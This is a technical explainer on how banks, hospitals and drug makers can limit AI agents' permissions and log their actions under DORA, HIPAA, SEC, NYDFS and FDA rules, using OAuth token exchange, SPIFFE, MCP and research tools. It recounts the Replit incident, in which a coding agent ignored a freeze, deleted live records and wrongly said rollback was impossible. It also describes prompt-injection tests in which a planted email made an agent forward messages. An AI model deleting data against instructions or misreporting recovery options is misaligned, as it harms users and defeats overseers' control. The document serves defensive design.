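EU law is much more specific. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general, so it covers agents without naming them. The bank in our example would probably serve its Irish customers through a subsidiary authorised in the EU, and DORA would bind that subsidiary.

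Article 9 of DORA requires firms to allow access to information and systems only as needed for legitimate, approved activities. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a technical standard that supplements DORA, requires them to assign access rights according to need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege. They must separate duties so that nobody can combine rights to get around a control, and restrict shared accounts so that they can always identify who did what. They must review access rights at least once a year, and every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

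The bank could not easily defend running the dispute agent under a case handler's login, because the log would record the agent's refunds as hers and the bank could not tell which of them had acted. Regular reviews are also awkward for an agent whose grants last only as long as a case. Six months later the grants have expired, so the reviewer should examine the template the bank creates them from.

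The standard's logging rules go beyond Article 12 of the AI Act. A firm must decide which events to log, covering areas such as access, system changes and network activity. It must protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, detect logging failures, and synchronise its clocks to a reliable source. Synchronisation matters because investigators cannot put events in order if the clocks behind the agent's log and the payments system differ by several minutes.

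DORA's standard sets no fixed retention period for these logs. The firm chooses one, taking account of its business and security objectives, its risk assessment and the reason for logging the event. The standard also does not require a log to show why an agent made a tool call, so a firm that follows every provision could have a perfect record that the agent read an account and paid £80 but no record of why.

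### US finance: strict records, scattered access rules

In the United States, the duties to limit access and to keep records come from different authorities. The strictest record-keeping rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. They must keep ledgers and certain other core records for six years, and many other records, including business communications, for three.

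A broker-dealer can keep these records electronically either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase or, since 2023, in a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail records every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible if there is one, and allows the firm to recreate the original.

Rule 17a-4 governs how firms keep records, not what an agent may do, and it covers only the kinds of record that the SEC's rules list. If a brokerage's agent emails a customer about her account, the firm must keep the email. It is less clear that the firm must keep the agent's intermediate tool calls, even though an investigator might learn more from them.

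In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, warned that AI agents may act without human validation or beyond the authority their users intended, misuse sensitive data, or work through so many steps that their results are hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access and data handling, deciding where a person must be involved, tracking agents' actions and decisions, and restricting their behaviour with guardrails. The report creates no new legal duties.

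The clearest American access rule for finance is Section 500.7 of the New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, which applies to banks, insurers and other companies the department licenses. They must limit each user's access to systems holding non-public information to what the user's job requires. They must also keep privileged accounts to a minimum and use them only for work that needs them. At least once a year, they must review all access, and they must promptly remove any that is no longer necessary. The current version took effect in May 2025.

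The regulation's language fits employees better than agents, which have no job in the ordinary sense. However, its definition of a privileged account includes service accounts, which software uses. A company would take a considerable risk by arguing that its agent is not a user, since the agent can expose the same data as an employee. It is safer to write down the agent's task, treat that task as its job, and check its access against what the task requires.

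Section 500.6 also requires companies to keep, for at least five years, the records needed to reconstruct material financial transactions. They must keep, for at least three years, audit trails that help detect and respond to harmful cybersecurity events.

### Model-risk guidance in three countries

Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Under this guidance, banks should list their models, have independent staff validate them and monitor how they perform. Supervisors disagree about whether the guidance should apply to AI agents, although it seems well suited to them.

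In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 model risk guidance. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. It still covers a conventional statistical model that calculates credit scores, but not an agent that reads the score and decides what to tell the applicant. US banks must still control their agents under their general duty to operate safely and soundly, but they have no agreed template for validating them.

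The UK's counterpart, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, has no such exclusion, and Addleshaw Goddard lists it among the existing rules that cover AI.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents as well as generative AI. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses, rate how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. The authority proposed a twelve-month transition period. The strength of the controls would depend on a risk assessment, so the guidelines would not specify which permissions a bank should remove.

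### Health records in the United States

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to write appeals when insurers refuse to pay for treatment. The agent needs the diagnosis, the treatment and the doctor's reasons for choosing it. It could do the job more easily with the patient's whole record, which might also describe a miscarriage or a stay in a psychiatric ward.

The minimum-necessary rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. A hospital must identify which groups of its staff need access, which kinds of information they need and under what conditions. It may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so.

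The rule does not apply when a hospital discloses information to another provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for that purpose, because a doctor may not know in advance which detail will matter. An agent that sends a patient's history to a specialist may therefore be exempt from a limit that applies to the appeals agent. The hospital would be wise to use separate permissions for the two tasks.

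HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic health information, suits agents unusually well because it requires systems to allow access only to those "persons or software programs" with access rights. A hospital therefore has to grant an agent its own access rights and can't treat it as an extension of whoever started it.

The Security Rule's audit controls also require the hospital to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. A hospital that stores log entries but never reviews them meets only part of this requirement. The rule does not list which events to record. It requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years, including their policies and required assessments, but lawyers disagree about whether this extends to every raw log.

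The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. Under the current rule, some measures are "addressable", which means a hospital may use an alternative or omit the measure if it documents why that is reasonable. The proposal would remove most of that flexibility. It would require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions. It would also require a written inventory of technology, which the department said should include AI software that handles health information. The current rule applies to hospitals until a final version takes effect.

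### Medicines: records of every change

Drug companies have to prove that each batch was made as the regulator approved. For electronic records, the main American rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Only authorised individuals may use the system that holds the records, and the system must check that a person has the authority to sign a record, alter it or carry out an operation.

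Part 11 also requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an agent in a tablet factory corrects a drying temperature from 65 to 56 degrees, an inspector must be able to see both figures and when the change happened. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, which for a batch record is usually until at least a year after the medicine's expiry date.

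The FDA has said since 2003 that it will use discretion in enforcing some of these provisions, including the one on audit trails. Companies still have to meet the underlying manufacturing rules, so few would risk editing a batch record without an audit trail.

Part 11 requires an audit trail of changes to records but not of reading them, so an agent could open every formula the company owns and the rule would not require a log entry. Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual. An agent can prepare the batch record for approval, but a person has to sign it, and the signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

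In July 2025 the European Commission proposed stricter rules in a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, the first part of that guide devoted to AI. The draft allows AI in critical applications (those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity) only if the model does not learn while in use and always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications.

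For less critical work, the draft permits language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. An agent might write a training document under these terms, but it could not decide whether to release a batch. Because the draft excludes language models from such decisions, least-privilege access and good logs would not help a company that wanted an exception.

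### The rules compared

| Rule | Access duty | Record duty | Retention period | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | No specific limit; firms must understand an agent's autonomy, risks and controls | Monitor customers' outcomes and produce evidence | At least three years for most complaint records; none set for agent logs | In force; page on agents published 24 November 2026 |
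| DORA and its technical standard | Least privilege, with reviews every six or twelve months | Event logs protected against tampering | Set by the firm according to risk | Applies since January 2025 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | None | Unalterable storage or a complete audit trail | Three or six years for most records | In force |
| 23 NYCRR 500.6 and 500.7 | Only what a user's job requires, with yearly reviews | Reconstruct transactions; detect cybersecurity events | Five years for transactions, three for security trails | In force; current access rule since May 2025 |
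| US model-risk guidance | None for agents | None for agents | None | Revised April 2026; agents out of scope |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Controls in proportion to risk | Inventory of AI uses, testing and monitoring | No fixed period | Proposed November 2025 |
| HIPAA | Minimum necessary; software needs its own access rights | Record and examine system activity | Six years for required documentation; disputed for raw logs | In force; stricter Security Rule proposed January 2025 |
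| 21 CFR Part 11 | Authorised individuals only | Time-stamped trail of every change | As long as the underlying record | In force, with some enforcement discretion |
| EU Annex 22 | No language models in critical applications | Evidence of testing and human review | Follows general manufacturing rules | Draft published July 2025 |

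## Giving an agent an identity and delegated authority

Many of these rules depend on a firm being able to tell who did what. DORA's technical standard restricts shared accounts for that reason, and HIPAA requires software to have its own access rights. When the dispute agent calls the payments system, its software presents a credential, data that shows the caller may use the service. If the credential does not identify both the agent and the person it is acting for, the payments system's log probably won't either.

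### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a case handler's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one credential for another, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes sharing personal and company credentials with agents as a common pattern that creates gaps in accountability. At the bank, for example, a case handler could pay a refund to a friend and blame the agent.

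An agent can also use a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose the dispute agent, a nightly accounting program and a reporting tool all share one account and one API key, which works like a password for software. The log can show that a refund came through this account, but not which program made it or for which customer. It may not have been any of the three, because anyone who finds the key can use it. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

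The agent can also have its own identity. For each task, it then receives a credential that identifies both the agent and whoever it is acting for. The standard calls this delegation. NIST recommends this approach, with each agent's identifier and permissions tied to the user or system that operates it.

| Arrangement | What an investigator can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Case handler's login | Someone or something used her login | Whether she or the agent acted |
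| Shared service account | Someone or something used the shared key | Which program acted, and for whom |
| Agent's own identity, with delegation | This agent's credential was used, with authority to act for this customer | Whether the action was correct |

### How a program proves its identity

An agent with its own identity needs a way to prove it. A stored password would bring back the problem of leaked keys. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this by giving running programs cryptographic identities, and a program called SPIRE implements the framework.

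A SPIRE component runs on each of the bank's machines. When the agent's software starts, it requests an identity from this component without a password. The component checks facts about the software, such as which system account it runs under, against a register that the bank's engineers maintain. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* calls this check workload attestation. If the facts match, the software receives a signed identity document with a name such as "disputes/refund-agent". The document expires soon, often within an hour, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

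SPIFFE identifies a program, but an investigator may want to know more about an agent. The name stays the same if an engineer rewrites the agent's prompt, the vendor updates its model, or a prompt injection manipulates it, so a manipulated agent can still authenticate. To show which version of the agent refused a claim, the bank has to record the model and prompt separately.

One open question is how long an agent's identity should last. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that the identity should be persistent and tied to the organisation, while the agent's capabilities should be short-lived and limited to a task. The dispute agent would receive a new grant for each case but keep one name for years, so an auditor could find all its work with one search.

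### A token exchange for the dispute agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without revealing their passwords. The software receives an access token, which it presents with each request. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets a program trade a token it holds for one that suits the next service. The dispute agent's software could use it to look up a customer's transactions:

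1. The customer logs in to the bank's app and opens dispute 4471. The app now holds a token that identifies her.
2. The agent's software sends her token to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It adds the agent's own identity document and asks for permission to read transactions.
3. The server validates both credentials and checks whether the bank's policy lets this agent act for this customer.
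4. The server issues a new token that is valid for five minutes.
5. The software attaches the new token to the lookup. The transactions service checks the token's signature, intended service, scope and expiry, and returns only this customer's transactions.

| Information | Field in the request | Field in the new token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | `subject_token` | `sub` | Customer 20318 |
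| Agent | `actor_token` | `act` | disputes/refund-agent |
| Intended service | `audience` | `aud` | Transactions service |
| Scope | `scope` | `scope` | Read transactions |
| Expiry | None; the server decides | `exp` | Five minutes after issue |

The token identifies the customer, so it does not work for her former husband's account. The software around the language model makes the call, so the token never needs to be in the model's input, and a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it.

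Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token identifies both parties, because the field for the agent is optional and the server decides whether to include it. A bank could follow the standard and still end up with impersonation, so an auditor should inspect a real token as well as the design.

Software can also request more access than the agent needs. According to Jones and colleagues, a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. If the software requests one token to read transactions and write refunds, and labels the permissions only "read" and "write", that token could also let the agent change transaction records. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

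The refund needs a separate token because the customer has no right to pay herself from the bank's money, so she cannot delegate that right to the agent. The agent's software requests the refund token in the agent's own name, for dispute 4471. The token alone shows only that the server allowed this use, so an investigator would also need the bank's record that the head of card disputes had approved it.

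Token expiry causes a problem when a merchant takes three weeks to reply and the customer is no longer logged in. For such cases the standard allows a refresh token, which software can use to obtain new access tokens. A refresh token that lasts for the whole dispute is convenient, but it is a standing privilege. The bank could instead have its server issue five-minute tokens only while its case system shows the dispute as open.

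Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key held by the agent's software, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

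### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and call tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. If the client calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the call and directs the client to an authorization server. The rejection should also list the permissions the call needs.

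The client must specify which MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for any other service. If the bank's refund tool runs on an MCP server that calls the payments system, the agent cannot send a payments token through that server. The MCP server needs its own token for the payments system, which it could obtain by token exchange.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol that web services use. A tool that runs on the same machine as the agent usually takes its credentials from the local environment, and these may be fixed keys. An auditor who is told that an agent "uses MCP" therefore still has to ask how each tool checks access.

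MCP also lets an agent's permissions grow during a task. If a call needs a permission the token lacks, the client can request a new token. Under the specification, it should ask for the earlier permissions as well as the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. If the dispute agent starts by reading a case file and later writes a letter through the same server, its new token covers both. The authorization server can refuse to issue that token, but the protocol does not require the client to give up permissions it has finished using.

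### Tokens that can only be narrowed

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose the dispute agent has a token for refunds of up to £100 and asks a sub-agent to refund £40. If the dispute agent passes on its own token, the sub-agent could refund up to £100.

The dispute agent could ask the authorization server for a narrower token. With a type of token called a macaroon, it can make one itself. The payments system creates the original macaroon using a secret key *k*, and each new restriction changes the signature:

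- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "refund token 88")
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "dispute 4471 only")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most £40")

HMAC combines a key with a text to produce a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The dispute agent holds *s*₁, adds the £40 restriction, and gives the sub-agent *s*₂ and the list of restrictions. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it would need *s*₁ to remove the £40 limit. When the sub-agent requests a refund, the payments system recalculates the signatures from *k* and checks that the refund meets every restriction.

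Researchers have built delegation designs for agents on this idea. CAPMAS, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, chooses a scope based on the meaning of the task and puts it into a macaroon. The cryptography prevents sub-agents from widening their permissions, but it cannot correct a scope that was too wide from the start, so the design depends on CAPMAS choosing the initial scope well.

Authenticated delegation, proposed by South and colleagues, uses existing identity protocols to link a user, an agent and the scope of its permissions. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, such designs depend on trusted sources of identity and a correct interpretation of the grant. A single authorization server can supply the identities inside one bank, but a bank and a merchant must each decide whether to trust the other's identities, and they must agree on what a permission such as "refund" covers.

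### Limits that several agents share

A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but the facts that justify an action can change later. The token cannot show how much of a limit other agents have used, or whether a case handler has just closed the dispute. It also contains no evidence that the customer's claim is genuine.

To illustrate the problem, Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item. It delegates the task to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed do not prevent this, because neither purchasing agent has more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

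The remedy is to keep the shared limit in one place and make each agent reserve part of it before acting. Once one purchasing agent reserves the only item, the other cannot reserve it. The system must check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could see that the item is available before either reserves it.

The same method works for money. Suppose a customer disputes two payments, of £70 and £60, and the dispute agent gives each to a different sub-agent with a £100 limit. The sub-agents could then refund £130 in total without sign-off. If they share a single £100 limit, reserving £70 for the first refund leaves £30, so the £60 refund goes to a case handler.

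Reservations also help when an agent retries a payment. If an £80 refund times out, the agent's software can send it again with the same identifier, and a payments system that detects duplicates will not pay twice. Ordinary programs usually retry this way. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan. It might split the £80 into two £40 refunds with new identifiers, which the payments system would treat as new requests. But if the bank keeps the original £80 reserved until it knows the outcome, only £20 remains and neither £40 refund can go through. The drawback is that a customer whose first refund did fail has to wait while someone checks.

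Bounded Agents, another design in the survey, tracks each session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on requests one at a time. A bank can meet the second condition fairly easily if all refunds pass through one payments system, but less easily if the sub-agents use several systems that keep separate budgets.

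### What revoking a credential can stop

Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. Suppose the dispute agent submits an £80 refund at 10:31. At 10:32 a case handler discovers that the claim is false, closes the dispute and revokes the agent's token. The payments system has already accepted the request and pays the customer at 10:33. The revocation prevents another refund, but the case handler would have to cancel this one in the payments system, if that system allows it.

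If the refund times out instead, revoking the token blocks a retry but does not show whether the money went out. The bank has to query the payments system to find out. Until it knows, it should keep a record of the request, the authority under which the agent made it, and the fact that the outcome is unknown.

Revocation has similar limits for data. It stops the agent from reading more transactions, but the agent may already have copied some into its notes, and the bank cannot recall a letter that the customer has received.

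Revoking one token does not necessarily revoke the tokens that a program obtained with it. Under the token exchange standard, the old and new tokens are not closely linked by default. If the bank cancels the customer's login token, the agent's five-minute token may keep working until it expires. A short lifetime limits the harm even if nobody passes on the revocation.

Delegation becomes more complicated when two agents share a sub-agent. Suppose the dispute agent and a complaints agent use the same letter-writing agent, and the bank withdraws the dispute agent's authority. VERA, also in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents delegation as a network of links. It removes the link from the dispute agent, and the letter-writing agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authority supports it. This requires an accurate, up-to-date record of every link.

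### NIST's project and the competing proposals

NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and asked for comments by 2 April. Besides its questions on least privilege and logging, NIST asks how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link the agent's identity to the person who approves that action. It also asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. When an agent combines data from several sources, NIST asks how an organisation can tell how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it.

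Booth and colleagues propose to answer these questions by adapting existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. NIST plans to build examples in its laboratories with commercially available technology and produce a practice guide based on them. The initial project covers agents that organisations run themselves and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. The project would help the bank with its dispute agent but not with the customers' agents that the FCA expects firms to recognise. NIST noted in its August post that a company may be unable to tell such an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given it her login.

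The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In mid-November 2026, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre had published a summary of the responses and begun taking feedback on a rolling basis, but had yet to publish a draft project description. In October, NIST had also published a blog post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

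Standards for delegation to agents are still unsettled. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, finds that existing specifications offer no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. An investigator tracing one refund through four services might therefore find the agent's identity in some logs but not others.

Several groups are working on the problem. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both named AAuth. One now informs work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, and the other would extend OAuth. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, is developing a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System. A bank that needs an agent now can use token exchange and SPIFFE, which already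 exist, but it may have to replace any parts it bases on these drafts.

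## Working out which permissions a task needs

A token can limit an agent to one dispute and £40, but someone has to work out the right limits. The goal is the smallest sufficient grant, which contains exactly the permissions the task needs.

### Permissions granted, used and needed

Suppose the bank launches the dispute agent with broad permissions. For 90 days, its engineers log which permissions the agent uses, and the head of card disputes works out which ones it needs to handle all the disputes it may receive.

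| Permission | Granted | Used in 90 days | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's card payments from the last 12 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read this customer's older card payments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read this customer's savings and loan accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Read other customers' payments | Yes | No | No |
| Read this dispute's case file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other disputes' case files | Yes | Yes | No |
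| Send letters to this customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send letters to anyone else | Yes | No | No |
| Refund up to £100 on this dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay refunds on other disputes | Yes | No | No |

The agent opened files from other disputes to see how case handlers had treated the same merchant, but in the bank's tests it decided just as well without them. It never read older payments because nobody disputed one during those 90 days. It still needs access to them, since UK law generally gives customers 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise.

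The excess ratio is the number of permissions granted divided by the number needed. Here it is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so the agent has twice as many permissions as it needs.

The ratio depends on what the bank counts. The agent needs all four of its tools, so counting tools gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, even though those tools can reach more customers' data and money than the task requires. Surapani and colleagues recommend defining least privilege at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments in each call and the amount of data a tool returns. The ratio also gives every permission equal weight, although access to every customer's payments is far more dangerous than access to one customer's savings account.

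### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent with a permission it did not need deleted a company's live data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts finished apps. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the production database, which holds an app's live data. Lemkin did not realise that the app used the same database for development.

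Lemkin declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. On 18 July (the date in the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry), the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation is generated text and poor evidence of what went wrong.

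Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him.

The agent had permission to change and delete data in the production database, which it did not need. It needed to change code and test data to build the app, and during the freeze it did not need to change anything. Replit's later design confirms this, because the agent can still build apps without that permission. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the production database take effect when the user publishes the app and approves them.

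The freeze was only an instruction, so nothing outside the model enforced it. Withdrawing the agent's write permissions until the freeze ended would have enforced it.

### Roles written by hand

The oldest way to set permissions is to have someone who knows the work write a role, a named set of permissions for a job. Microsoft (2026) recommends basing an agent's roles on the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and separating read roles from write roles. The bank could have one role for gathering evidence and another for paying refunds. The head of card disputes can read and approve these roles, and an auditor can compare them with the permissions the agent actually has.

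Roles tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team adds a broad write permission and rarely looks at the role again. Some teams never write a proper role, and AWS lists giving an agent access to every available tool as a common mistake.

Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that during every task, an agent with fixed credentials has access to all the tools its role might need, even if the role is carefully defined. Noyan proposes treating the role as an upper limit on the agent's permissions and using a classifier to narrow them for each task.

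### Trimming by observed use

Another method is to grant broad permissions at first, log which ones the agent uses and remove the rest. Many can usually be removed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

If the bank trims the dispute agent's grant after 90 days, five permissions remain. They include unneeded access to other disputes' files but not the access to older payments that the agent needs. Since the agent needs five permissions, the excess ratio still falls to 5 ÷ 5 = 1, the same as if the grant were exactly right. The bank should therefore count surplus and missing permissions separately.

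A month later, a customer disputes a £45 payment from just over a year ago. The agent searches for the payment, gets an empty list and rejects her claim. If the transactions service returned an error instead, the agent's software could pass the case to a case handler.

A longer trial can still miss rare cases. Suppose disputes over payments this old arrive at random, about two a year. The chance that none arrives during a 90-day trial is e^(−2 × 90/365), or about 61%. For a year-long trial, it is still about 14%.

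Removing unused permissions would probably not have protected SaaStr's data either. The agent was developing an app on the live database, so a log would have shown regular, legitimate use of its write permission. Replit had to separate the development database from the live one before it could remove the agent's write access to live data without blocking its development work.

Removing a permission and running the task again is a better test of need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the permissions requested in the rule files that coding agents read. It removes one permission at a time and marks that permission as unnecessary for the task if the agent's work passes the same tests with and without it. The bank could rerun settled disputes this way. The test would show that the agent does not need other disputes' files, but it would reveal the need for older payments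 only if the bank included an old dispute.

### Deriving a policy from the task description

A policy written for each task can avoid the problem of rare permissions. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a prototype called Conseca in which a separate language model writes the policy. This model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and context that the developer has chosen to trust, but not emails or other material that an attacker could have written. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy, so a prompt injection cannot make the check allow an action that the policy forbids.

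In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. Each rule includes a human-readable reason.

For dispute 4471, the trusted context could be the customer's number and the date and amount of the payment, all from the bank's own records. The policy could then cap the refund at the disputed £60 and include older payments only if the disputed payment was old.

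Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an email and file agent on 20 tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

To test whether Conseca blocks inappropriate actions, researchers planted an email asking for messages about security weaknesses to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails.

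The method fails when the right permissions depend on something the policy model is not allowed to read. For example, a merchant might reply that it has already sent the customer's refund to another card. The agent then needs to check that card, but a policy written before the reply would not allow it. A new task raises a similar problem, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent can safely start again with a fresh policy but then loses what it has learned.

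The request often does not state the limits on what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of the automatic permission checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

The checkers wrongly approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and stronger models did not consistently do better. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' outputs. When the researchers stated the rules and reran the tasks, none of the agents proposed an action that broke them. The bank therefore still needs written roles, which a policy derived from the task can narrow.

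An OAuth scope typically covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, regardless of who receives the money. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), instead derives permission for a specific operation from the user's request. On its developers' own benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. Surapani and colleagues caution that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to allow more than the user intended.

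### The smallest set that covers a plan

If the agent first lists the calls it intends to make, ordinary software can calculate which permissions they require. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Each permission *v* has a cost, and *x*(*v*) is 1 if the grant includes it and 0 if not:

- Minimise the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all permissions.
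- For every call in the plan, include at least one permission that allows it.

MiniScope sets the cost of a permission to the number of operations it allows. Suppose the dispute agent plans to list payments and look up a merchant, and the bank's systems offer three permissions:

| Permission | Allows listing payments | Allows looking up merchants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Yes | No | 4 |
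| Merchants | No | Yes | 4 |
| Dispute evidence | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Choosing the lowest-weight permission for each call separately gives Payments and Merchants, with a total weight of 8. MiniScope would choose Dispute evidence, with a weight of 5. Overlapping permissions are common in real services. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations have more than one possible chain of permissions.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They compared it with asking language models to choose the smallest set of permissions. For tasks that involved several applications, the models' choices allowed from 1.12 times (GPT-5) to 2.19 times (Qwen3-30B, a small open model) as many operations as MiniScope's. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

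They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected other services with what the advertised functions needed. Six of the connections asked for too much:

| Connection | Operations allowed by request | Operations allowed by MiniScope's choice | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 | 1.56 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |
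| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 1.76 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 1.67 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 | 1.10 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, offered only reading but requested permission to change and delete emails.

MiniScope can be only as precise as the permissions a service offers. If the payments system has a single permission for refunds, MiniScope will select it, but limiting the agent to one dispute or to £100 requires a check on each call's arguments. MiniScope also does not rely on the agent's plan, which a prompt injection may have altered, so it asks the user to approve new permissions. At the bank, the customer cannot approve access to the bank's money, so the role would have to set the outer limit on the agent's permissions.

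A task sometimes has no single smallest grant that is sufficient. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those from Google's, at least two sufficient grants were minimal and neither contained the other. For example, an agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, can have either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across more services. MiniScope's cost measure favours the first, but a bank worried about altered records might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

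### Choosing the plan before the permissions

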